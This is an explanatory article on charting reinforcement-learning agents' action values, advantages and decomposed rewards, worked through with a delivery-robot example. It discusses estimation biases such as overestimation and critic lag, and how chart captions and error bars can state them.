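# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by comparing their possible actions in charts and trees

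## What do an action's value and advantage say about a choice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. These agents play video games, steer robots and recommend drug treatments. Most recent ones choose their actions with neural networks, and people can't tell why an agent made a choice by looking at the numbers inside its network. One way to explain a choice is to compare the reward the agent could expect from the action it took with what it could expect from each alternative. Researchers show this comparison as a bar chart, with a bar for every action, or as a tree in which the branches are actions and the nodes are the situations that follow.

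People most often ask intelligent systems why they take an action and why they do not take another, according to earlier research cited in *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface built around these two questions and a third, which is when an agent takes a given action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 90 works that explain single actions. Of these, 54 point to the features of the situation that mattered to the choice, and 31 show what the agent could expect to follow from it, as charts and trees of possible actions do.

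### From reward to value

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, written π. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and the agent picks at random according to those probabilities.

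What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives the example of a single reward of 1 at the end of a journey. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

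The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The expectation averages over randomness in both the environment and the policy's later actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the basic concepts, stresses that the first action need not come from the policy. This makes the Q-value useful for explanation, because it is defined even for actions the agent would never take.

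The state value, V(s), is the expected return when the policy chooses the first action too. It is therefore the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy achieves on average from that state.

These quantities all differ from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. An action with a tall bar on a chart of action values may bring a negative reward now and a positive one twenty steps later.

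The height of the bars also depends on γ, which the designer sets. Murphy gives the example of a column of three squares, with an exit worth 1 below the bottom square and an exit worth 0 above the top one. The agent can move up or down. Suppose it is in the middle square and will act optimally after this move. With γ = 0, both moves have value 0 because neither brings an immediate reward. With γ = 1, both have value 1 because an agent that goes up can turn round and still get the full reward. The chart shows a preference only when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.73.

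### A delivery robot at a fork

A delivery robot reaches a fork where it can take the LONG route, the SHORT route or the LIFT, with action values of 7, 6 and 5. (For a real agent, these would be estimates and may be wrong.) Each value already accounts for anything that makes that option worse, such as possible crowding on the short route or a slow lift. Because the robot never returns to the fork, the values depend on what it does afterwards, not on how it chooses at the fork. Its policy at the fork can therefore change without changing the three values.

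Suppose first that the policy is greedy, meaning it always takes the highest-value action. The robot then goes LONG every time, so V = 7, and the advantages are 0 for LONG, −1 for SHORT and −2 for LIFT.

Now suppose that the policy takes LONG with probability 0.6, SHORT with 0.3 and LIFT with 0.1. Then

V = 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5

and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Weighted by the same probabilities, they cancel out:

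0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0

The weighted average of the advantages is zero for every policy in every state. The weighted average of the action values is V by definition, so subtracting V from each of them makes the average zero.

A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action, so that action's advantage is exactly 0 even if it is a bad choice. For example, a robot that always took the LIFT would have V = 5 and advantages of +2, +1 and 0, with the 0 belonging to the LIFT. Readers can tell that the LIFT is a bad choice from the bars of the two unchosen actions, which stand above the line.

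A chart of the raw action values has three bars rising from zero to 7 for LONG, 6 for SHORT and 5 for LIFT, perhaps with the chosen action in a darker colour. The bars look similar, since LIFT is still about seven tenths the height of LONG. In a chart of advantages for the stochastic policy, the LONG bar rises 0.5 above zero, while SHORT falls 0.5 below it and LIFT falls 1.5 below. This makes the differences easier to see, but the chart no longer shows how high or low the values are overall. Values of 107, 106 and 105 would give the same chart, and so would −93, −94 and −95, where every route is disastrous and LONG is only the least bad.

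### Which zero line?

The state value is only one of the numbers a chart can subtract. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021), a paper on how agents update their policies, defines the advantage of an action over any reference value at all. The robot's bars come out differently with each choice of baseline:

| Baseline | Amount subtracted | LONG | SHORT | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw action values) | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
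| Best action | 7 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| State value, probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Plain average of the actions | 6 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| State value, policy that always takes the LIFT | 5 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

Each row subtracts a single baseline from all three values, so the ranking and the gaps stay the same, but the signs can change. SHORT is negative in two rows, zero in one and positive in the other two, so its colour would change in a chart that shows gains in green and losses in red. The baseline doesn't affect a comparison between two actions, since LONG beats LIFT by 2 in every row. But for a question about one action, such as "was SHORT a good choice?", readers can't interpret the sign unless the caption states the baseline.

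Readers can misinterpret a chart of advantages even when the arithmetic is correct. Murphy describes the dueling network, which has separate outputs for the state value and each action's advantage. In theory, the network should subtract the largest advantage from all of them, which puts the best action at zero. Practitioners usually subtract the average instead because it seems to work better. The robot acts greedily and its true advantages are 0, −1 and −2, but a chart made after subtracting the average would show +1, 0 and −1.

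A chart of the policy's probabilities differs from a chart of values or advantages, because different policies can turn the same values into very different probabilities. Murphy compares two common rules on two pairs of value estimates, 5.1 and 4.9, and 9 and 1. The ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 takes the better action 95% of the time for both pairs. The Boltzmann rule makes probabilities grow exponentially with the estimates, and at a temperature of 1 it takes the better action 55% of the time for the first pair and practically always for the second. For the robot's values of 7, 6 and 5, the Boltzmann rule gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A tall probability bar may therefore reflect a large difference in expected return or almost none.

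### One deviation, then the usual policy

OpenAI defines the advantage on the assumption that the agent acts according to its policy "forever after". The number on the LIFT bar therefore covers only the case where the robot takes the lift this once and then follows its policy as usual. A person looking at the chart may well have a broader question in mind, such as whether the robot ought to be using lifts, and the answer to that can differ from what the number suggests.

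Suppose the robot returns to the fork after every delivery. Each round, LONG gives a reward of 7, SHORT gives 6 and the third route gives 5, with a discount of 0.9 per round. Always going LONG is worth 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70. Going SHORT once and LONG ever after is worth 6 + 0.9 × 70 = 69, so the advantage of SHORT is −1. Always going SHORT is worth 60, which is 10 less than always going LONG, but the bar shows a loss of only 1 because the advantage measures the effect of going SHORT once.

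An advantage's sign can mislead as well as its size. Suppose that the robot from the earlier example passes the fork only once, without discounting, and that the lift opens on a landing where the policy turns left and collects 5, though turning right would bring 9. At the fork, the LIFT bar still shows 5 because the calculation assumes the left turn. Under the greedy policy, LIFT has an advantage of −2 and looks like the worst of the three options. If the policy turned right at the landing, LIFT would rise to 9 and clearly be the best option. The fault shows up only in a chart of the landing, where turning right has an advantage of +4.

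Advantages can help one judge a permanent change of policy if one looks at all the states together. By the policy improvement theorem, if a new policy chooses, in every state, an action whose advantage under the old policy is zero or more, the new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere. Murphy proves this for a new policy that always takes the highest-valued action. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as following the old one throughout, and the same reasoning applies to each further step of the new policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) gives the matching test for an optimal policy, which is that no action has a positive advantage in any state. The greedy robot passes this test at the fork but fails it at the landing, so a chart that covers only the fork would miss the failure.

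### Action trees and decision trees

An action tree can show the fork and the landing in one picture. The root is the fork, and its three branches are labelled LONG 7, SHORT 6 and LIFT 5, with a thicker line for the one the robot takes. Each branch ends at the place where that route leads. Two more branches, left 5 and right 9, leave the landing. Where the outcome of an action is random, its branch splits again, and the action's value is the average of the values below it, weighted by their probabilities. Textbooks use the same structure in what Murphy calls backup diagrams, which show a state as an open circle, an action taken in it as a filled circle, and the states that may follow as more open circles.

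A decision tree looks similar but contains different information. It branches on features of the state. For the robot, it might branch on whether the parcel is heavy, then on whether the battery is below 20%, and end at a leaf labelled LONG. It shows the conditions under which the policy picks an action, but not the expected returns or what the other routes would have led to. In PolicyExplainer, Mishra and colleagues fit a decision tree to the agent's choices and read off which features, and which ranges of their values, lead to each action. In their example of an agent that recommends HIV drugs, the features include the number of infected lymphocytes. Saulières lists 27 works that use decision trees, either as the policy itself or as an imitation of it, and classifies them as explanations of whole policies.

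Whether an action tree is part of how an agent chooses also depends on the agent. Many agents use a policy learned in advance to turn the state into an action, without comparing possible futures at that moment. An action tree drawn for such an agent is added from outside. Other agents search. They run a model of the environment forward from the current state, score the possible futures, take the first action of the best one and start again in the next state. Murphy calls this decision-time planning, and it is much slower than applying a ready-made policy. In these agents, the look-ahead tree is part of the computation that selects the action.

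### Why the list of actions has to be fixed

Three bars cover everything the robot could do at the fork. OpenAI distinguishes environments like Atari games and Go, which have a finite number of moves, from the control of a physical robot, where an action is a set of real numbers such as forces or angles. Murphy notes that the highest-valued action is easy to find when the list is small and finite. With continuous actions, finding it takes an optimisation procedure or a second network trained to predict it. If the delivery robot had to choose a steering angle, a chart could show only a sample of angles, and the best one might lie between two of those shown.

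If the list includes every action, a reader who has the policy's probabilities can also check the advantages by multiplying each one by its action's probability and adding the results. If the sum is not zero, the baseline is not the state value, the values belong to a different policy, or the estimates are inconsistent with one another. This check doesn't work if some actions are missing.

A bar chart can easily show every option, but a tree that does so grows quickly. A robot with three options at every junction has 3 possible paths after one junction and 59,049 after ten, not counting any branches for chance outcomes.

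## Where do the displayed values come from, and when are they wrong?

The delivery robot's values of 7, 6 and 5 were given, but a real agent has only estimates, learned from the rewards it received in training. Some agents never estimate action values at all. Readers need to know which part of the agent produced the numbers in a chart, and which policy they describe, to interpret it correctly.

### Q-networks

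The simplest source is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimated value for each action. A chart can show these values directly. The agent chooses the action with the highest value, except when it occasionally acts at random to explore.

DQN learns by a rule called Q-learning. After each step, the rule moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

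Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Only r comes from the environment. The rest of the target is another of the network's estimates, so an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it. Training estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping. DQN computes the target with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and updates that copy at intervals so that the target stays fixed between updates.

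### Dueling networks

A chart can also use the separate state-value and advantage outputs of a dueling network, but anyone plotting them should first check how the network combines them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) explains that if the network simply adds the two outputs, their sum doesn't determine either one. For the robot, a state value of 7 with advantages of 0, −1 and −2 gives action values of 7, 6 and 5. A state value of 100 with advantages of −93, −94 and −95 gives the same three action values. Training corrects only the sum, so the network could end up with either set.

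Subtracting either the largest advantage or the average removes this freedom. Subtracting the largest makes the state output equal the best action's value, which is the correct state value for a greedy policy. Wang, Schaul and colleagues chose the average because it makes training more stable: the advantages have to keep up only with changes in their mean, not with every change in the best action. However, this leaves both outputs "off-target by a constant". For the greedy robot, the state output would be 6 when the state value is 7. The action values are still right, so it is safest to add the two outputs and then subtract the baseline named in the caption.

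The dueling design can also make the bars more accurate. Wang, Schaul and colleagues tested it in a small world of corridors where they could compute the exact action values. With five actions, dueling and ordinary networks learned at about the same speed. When the researchers raised the total to 10 or 20 by adding actions that did nothing, the dueling network had the smaller error, because similar actions could share what its state output had learned.

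### Critics that estimate only the state value

Many agents have one network that outputs the policy's probabilities and another, the critic, that estimates values during training. In the widely used advantage actor-critic method, the critic estimates only V(s). Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the method gets an advantage from it. The agent follows its policy for d steps. The method adds up the discounted rewards, adds the critic's value for the state the agent has reached and subtracts its value for the starting state:

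A ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_{d−1} + γᵈV(s_d) − V(s₀)

Suppose the critic gives the fork a value of 6.5. The robot goes LONG, collects a reward of 2 and reaches a corridor that the critic values at 5. Without discounting, the estimated advantage of LONG is 2 + 5 − 6.5 = +0.5. The calculation gives no estimate for SHORT or LIFT, because the robot didn't take them. Any good or bad luck on this one trip also affects the estimate for LONG.

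A chart with all three bars needs an outcome for each action. If a model of the environment can supply the reward and the next state, each bar shows r + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states. Otherwise, one can reset a simulator to the fork, take each action in turn and record what follows. With a model, each bar depends on the critic's value for a different next state. If the critic is 1 too high for the corridor and 1 too low for the place where SHORT leads, the gap between the two bars is wrong by 2.

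### When probabilities can stand in for values

As the ε-greedy example showed, a policy's probabilities don't generally show how far apart the actions' values are. Nachum and colleagues point out that if reward is the only objective and one policy is best, that policy gives its preferred action a probability of 1 and the others 0, however small the difference in value.

There is an exception for agents that also receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, which designers add to encourage exploration. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. A number τ, called the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. In a given state, the best policy is the one that maximises

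Σ π(a) [Q(a) − τ log π(a)]

where Q(a) now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. To find this policy, define a "soft" state value and a candidate policy:

V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

π\*(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

The definition of V ensures that the candidate's probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the second line gives Q(a) = V + τ log π\*(a). Putting this into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

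V − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π\*(a))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The best policy is therefore π\* itself, and for this policy

Q(a) − V = τ log π\*(a)

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) call the left-hand side the soft advantage in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. For the robot's values and a temperature of τ = 1, V is 7.41 and the Boltzmann rule gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which differ by 1, as the routes' values do. With τ = 0.1, the same probabilities would mean gaps of only 0.1, so a reader needs to know the temperature to work out the gaps from the probabilities.

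Soft advantages are never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. Their weighted average is minus the temperature times the entropy, which is −0.83 in this example, whereas the weighted average of ordinary advantages is zero. So a chart of soft advantages would fail the zero-sum check even if every number on it were right.

The identity holds for the policy that is optimal with the bonus included. If training stops early, the probabilities may not match the values. Nachum and colleagues also built an agent called Unified PCL, in which one network outputs action values and the formula converts them into probabilities. The two always match because one is computed from the other, so the match is no evidence that the values are accurate.

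Some methods penalize the agent for moving away from a reference policy π̃, such as an earlier version of the agent. In *Trust-PCL* (2017), where this penalty has weight λ, the soft advantage becomes (τ + λ) log π\*(a) − λ log π̃(a). If τ = 0 and LONG is twice as probable as SHORT under both policies, the two routes have equal values, and the agent prefers LONG only because the reference policy does.

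The overall height of the bars can't be determined from action probabilities, just as it can't from advantages. Belomestny and colleagues show that infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For any choice of soft state values, there are rewards that produce those values and under which that policy is still optimal.

### The exploring policy or the greedy one?

An accurate estimate can still describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. During training, many agents use the ε-greedy rule, which makes some moves at random, and the designer switches these random moves off afterward. Q-learning's target uses the highest action value in the next state, so it estimates the value of the greedy policy even while the agent explores. SARSA, another standard rule, uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random, so its estimates are for the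 exploring policy.

The difference can be large near a hazard. Suppose an agent has four moves, one of which costs 20, and it picks a move at random 10% of the time. Each step beside the hazard then adds

0.1 × ¼ × (−20) = −0.5

to the expected return. Now give the delivery robot a fourth route, a ramp with six steps beside a drop, worth 8 to a greedy robot that never falls. If a fall costs 20 but doesn't end the trip, SARSA's value for the ramp is about 8 − 6 × 0.5 = 5, ignoring discounting. A chart of SARSA values would place the ramp below LONG at 7, although a robot that had stopped exploring would do better on the ramp. Such a chart makes penalties look more likely than they are.

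Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) warn of this mismatch in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They explain that exploring less during training doesn't solve it, because a chart also needs good values for the unchosen actions, and the agent learns those by trying them. In a small grid world with cliffs, they compared the values the agents had learned with the exact values of the greedy policy. The average error fell to nearly zero for both a SARSA-type and a Q-learning-type method, with 10% exploration at the end of training. The mismatch was evidently small on average, though the error could have been larger in the few squares beside a cliff.

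### Why the tallest bar tends to be too tall

Suppose that the estimates describe the right policy and are correct on average, but each one is off by some random amount. The highest of them will still tend to be too high, because an action is more likely to come out on top if its estimate happens to be an overestimate. Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Applied to three routes with an average value of 6, they are:

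| True values of the routes | Average excess of the highest estimate over that route's true value | How often the best route comes out on top |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 0.85 | (all equal) |
| 6.4, 6, 5.6 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 8, 6, 4 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 9, 6, 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the robot's true values of 7, 6 and 5, a noisy chart would therefore put the wrong route on top about one time in four. The correction matters here because Smith and Winkler originally gave the excess for this row as only 0.22. More options make the problem worse. For equally good options, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an excess of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Shared errors do less harm, because an error that raises every bar equally doesn't change which action ranks highest.

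Q-learning repeats this selection throughout training because its target contains a maximum. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) traced the method's overestimates to that maximum. Bootstrapping then carries the excess back to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in a simple problem with k actions, n episodes and normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. This bound is of order σ√(k log k)/√n, so it grows with the noise and the number of actions, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

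Double Q-learning counters the bias by using one set of estimates to pick the best next action and another to supply its value. If the first set overrates an action by chance, the second is unlikely to overrate it by the same amount. Van Hasselt showed that this method sometimes produces underestimates. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) compared several methods on problems with a single choice among many options. Double Q-learning and a related method that uses more than two sets of estimates gave values that were too low, while the other existing methods gave values that were too high. The errors grew with the number of options. The paper's own method almost matched the true maximum after 10,000 training steps, but one of its settings can move the bias from negative to positive. A reader who knows only that the designers "corrected for overestimation" therefore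 can't tell whether the remaining error makes the values too high or too low.

### Comparing estimates with real returns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared the values that trained DQN agents predicted in Atari games with the discounted returns they went on to obtain. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates climbed. In Pong, the agent played optimally even though its values were slightly inflated. An error that raises every action's value equally doesn't change their ranking, so inflated bars in a chart don't always mean poor choices.

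The same paper introduced Double DQN, in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value. This reduced overestimation, but Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute this to the target network, which is an older copy of the current one and so tends to share its errors. Their method trains two sets of value outputs, using each to help train the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and played better in 47.

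When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set of outputs its own network, the estimates were often lower than the real returns. When they also gave each network its own training data, the estimates dropped further and the agent played substantially worse. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's bars are accurate.

These measurements compare predictions with returns only for the actions that the agents took. Unchosen actions produced no returns, so the measurements are little help in judging the bars that a chart shows for those actions. The reported figures are also averages, so an estimate that is 2 too high in one state cancels one that is 2 too low in another.

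### Actions the agent rarely tried

Readers have good reason to trust the bars for unchosen actions less, because the agent tries those actions less often. For example, an agent with four actions might visit a state 10,000 times, always prefer the same action there and explore 10% of the time. It would take the preferred action about 9,250 times and each of the others about 250 times. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the agent simply averages them, the typical error is 0.10 for the preferred action and 0.63 for each of the others.

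If a game has 18 actions, the most that any Atari game uses, and the agent explores 1% of the time, each unchosen action gets only five or six tries and the typical error rises to about 4. Agents usually explore more at the beginning of training, which adds tries. But the agent acted differently after those early tries than it would now, so their returns may no longer apply.

A neural network estimates each state's value partly from similar states, instead of keeping a separate average for each one. This helps where data are scarce but also creates errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with ten actions that all had the same true value in every state. For each action, they fitted a smooth curve to the exact values at a number of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. Although the data contained no noise, the ten curves differed, and the highest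 estimate was above the true value in almost every state. More flexible curves passed through every known point but strayed further from the true values between those points. A bar chart of the estimates for one of those states would show bars of different heights, even though the actions were equally good.

The problem is most serious in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as past treatment decisions, and can't try actions itself. If the records contain no examples of an action in situations like the present one, the network extrapolates the action's value, and the chart shows it as a bar like any other. It would help readers to see how often the training data contain each action in similar states, perhaps as a count under each bar.

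### Critics that lag or see too little

A critic that estimates state values doesn't take a maximum over actions, but its estimates can still be wrong if it learns more slowly than the policy changes. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, studied this in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. On simulated walking and running tasks, they measured the critic's error by subtracting its value for the starting state from the return the agent then obtained. The errors were large with one critic update per round of training but hovered around zero with about 50 or more. With those extra updates, vanilla policy gradient performed as well as or better than PPO, a more elaborate and very popular method.

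Wang, Zhang and Gao think the critic's values become outdated because a small change in the policy can change the true values a great deal, while the critic's output changes only gradually. The number of updates per round is often just a software default. They list four common libraries whose defaults range from 5 to 80, so the same algorithm could yield accurate or badly outdated values depending on which library the designer used. Their tasks had continuous actions and they measured only state values, so it remains to be tested whether per-action bars computed from such a critic would be equally accurate.

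Some critics estimate values well. In *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026), a critic's values for different positions and headings had nearly the same pattern as averages over independent simulated runs, both for a fixed policy and for the agent's final learned policy. The method had access to the rules of motion in these tests, which is a favourable case.

More training doesn't correct a critic whose input leaves out important information. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a critic that receives one quantity, v, while another stays hidden. The critic's formula has a constant, a term in v and a term in v². The correct coefficient for v² is 1.11, but the critic learns 16.7. The formula could represent the correct values exactly, so the error doesn't come from a lack of flexibility. It arises because the hidden quantity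 and the agent's control largely cancel out, which makes v appear to drift almost at random. Large values of v then seem to last, and the critic greatly overestimates their importance. Bars computed from this critic's values for the next states would greatly exaggerate the differences between actions that lead to different values of v.

### What the chart should state

Whether these errors matter depends on the gap between the bars. Wang, Schaul and colleagues report that, after training with Double DQN on the Atari game Seaquest, the best action's estimated value exceeded the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. On a chart with bars 15 centimetres tall, that difference would be less than half a millimetre. If the axis ran from 14.95 to 15.05 instead, it would fill two fifths of the height and look decisive. The researchers note that a little noise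 in training is enough to reorder actions this close.

An axis that starts at zero shows how good the situation is overall, provided the values are positive, while a narrow axis makes the differences between actions easier to see. The chart should state its range, and charts of several states should share one range if readers are to compare them. Showing whether a gap of 0.04 is real requires error bars, which are most useful when they describe the gap itself. If two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the robot's gap of 1 between LONG and SHORT could easily be noise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.45, and the gap is more than twice that. The error bars on the individual estimates would look the same in both cases.

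One way to get error bars is to fit several value networks to the same policy, each on a different sample of data, and measure how much the gap between two actions' values varies across the networks. Retraining the whole agent several times doesn't work, because each run may produce a different policy with different true values. The error bars also miss any error that all the networks share. If ten networks all overestimate the gap by 3, the error bars will be short but around a wrong number, and only a comparison with real returns would reveal the error.

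Error bars don't correct the excess in the tallest bar either. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine each estimate with the value expected beforehand. Suppose routes in the building are typically worth 6, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. Estimates of 7, 6 and 5 then move halfway towards 6 and become 6.5, 6 and 5.5. The ranking stays the same, and the bias disappears if the prior expectation was right. Ben-Haim points out the difficulty of deciding where that expectation should come from.

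A caption for the robot's chart could read: "The chart shows the estimated total reward for taking each route once and then always choosing the highest-valued action. The values come from a Q-network trained with Double DQN and have not been checked against real returns. Error bars show one standard deviation of the gap to LONG, calculated from ten networks fitted to the same policy. The axis runs from 0 to 8."

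## How do reward bars show why one action is preferred?

The delivery robot's chart shows that LONG beats SHORT by 1, but not whether the long route is better because it is quicker, cheaper or safer. Reward decomposition shows the reason by splitting each bar into parts, one for each type of reward. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Russell and Zimdars divided action values among several sub-agents to make learning easier. Juozapaitis and colleagues later used the same division to explain an agent's choices.

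### One value for each type of reward

Many reward functions are already sums. The robot's designer might give it 10 for a delivery, subtract something for battery use and subtract more for collisions. Normally the agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, it receives a list, or vector, with one entry for each type of reward c, and the entries add up to the usual reward:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

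The agent then learns a separate action value for each type. Q_c(s,a) is the same as Q(s,a) except that it counts only rewards of type c. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the components add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

This is true of any policy, as long as all the components describe the same one. Here are the robot's three routes:

| Route | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
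|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONG | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| SHORT | 10 | −1 | −3 | 6 |
| LIFT | 7.8 | −0.5 | −2.3 | 5 |

The long route uses the most power but avoids people. The short one is crowded. The lift saves power, but it sometimes gets stuck, which lowers the expected delivery reward to 7.8.

### Reward differences and minimal explanations

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of components from the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation (RDX):

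Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive bar is a reason for a₁ and a negative bar is a reason for a₂. The bars add up to the difference between the two actions' total values.

| Comparison | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LONG over SHORT | 0 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| LONG over LIFT | +2.2 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +2 |
| SHORT over LIFT | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1 |

Delivery has the tallest bar for every route, but it doesn't affect the choice between LONG and SHORT because both routes earn the same delivery reward. The robot chooses LONG because avoiding collisions is worth more than the extra battery power.

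Three bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 with over ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. For such cases they define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the most important reasons. It starts from the total disadvantage of the preferred action:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the types where Δ_c < 0

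The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs this disadvantage:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which Σ Δ_c > d, summing over c in M

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. A program can find this set by adding the positive reasons, largest first, until their sum exceeds d.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. It uses the sum of those reasons without the smallest one:

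v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, both over c in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M of negative reasons for which Σ |Δ_c| > v, summing over c in M

Compared with SHORT, LONG has a total disadvantage d of 2, all from battery use. Its collision advantage of 3 is enough to outweigh this alone. Removing that advantage leaves v = 0, which is less than the battery disadvantage of 2, so the explanation includes both components: LONG is preferred because its lower collision risk outweighs its higher battery use.

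For LONG over LIFT, d is 2.5. Collision comes first, but its advantage of 2.3 is slightly less than d. Adding delivery brings the sum to 4.5, so the explanation needs both. Leaving out delivery, the smaller of the two, gives a v of 2.3. The battery disadvantage of 2.5 is greater than v, which confirms that neither reason is enough alone.

A minimal explanation can leave out real disadvantages. For SHORT over LIFT, delivery's advantage of 2.2 outweighs the combined disadvantage of 1.2, and v is 0. One negative reason is enough to exceed 0, so MSX⁻ contains only the larger one, collision, and a reader wouldn't learn that the lift also saves power. If the preferred action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, although the strict inequality in their formula would require one positive reason.

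### Why all components must assume the same next action

The components in a chart can add up correctly and still represent a future that no policy could bring about. This happens with the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed to speed up learning. Each component of the reward usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its values are easier to learn than those of the total reward. In a test where an agent collected fruit on a grid, HRA used one component for each possible fruit location and clearly outperformed a DQN with the same network. It also exceeded human performance at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

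HRA updates each component by ordinary Q-learning, as if no other rewards existed. The target for component c is

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′)

The maximum can fall on a different next action for each component. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), the method Juozapaitis and colleagues use, first finds the next action with the highest total:

a⁺ = the action a′ that maximises Σ Q_c(s′,a′)

It then uses that action in every component's target:

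r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺)

Suppose the robot is in a hallway one step before the fork, the step brings no reward and there is no discounting. For each component, HRA takes the best value available at the fork, which is 10 for delivery, −0.5 for battery (from LIFT) and 0 for collisions (from LONG). These values become its bars for stepping towards the fork, with a total of 9.5. Together they describe a guaranteed delivery that uses almost no power and involves no collisions, which no route offers. drQ adds the components first, finds that LONG has the highest total and copies LONG's values of 10, −3 and 0, which give the correct total of 7.

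This overestimation can also lead to worse choices. If a side door in the hallway led to a guaranteed reward of 8, an HRA robot would pass it by for an estimated 9.5 and then collect only 7. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the overestimation to swapping the order of the maximum and the sum. The sum of the separate maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only if a single action is best for every component.

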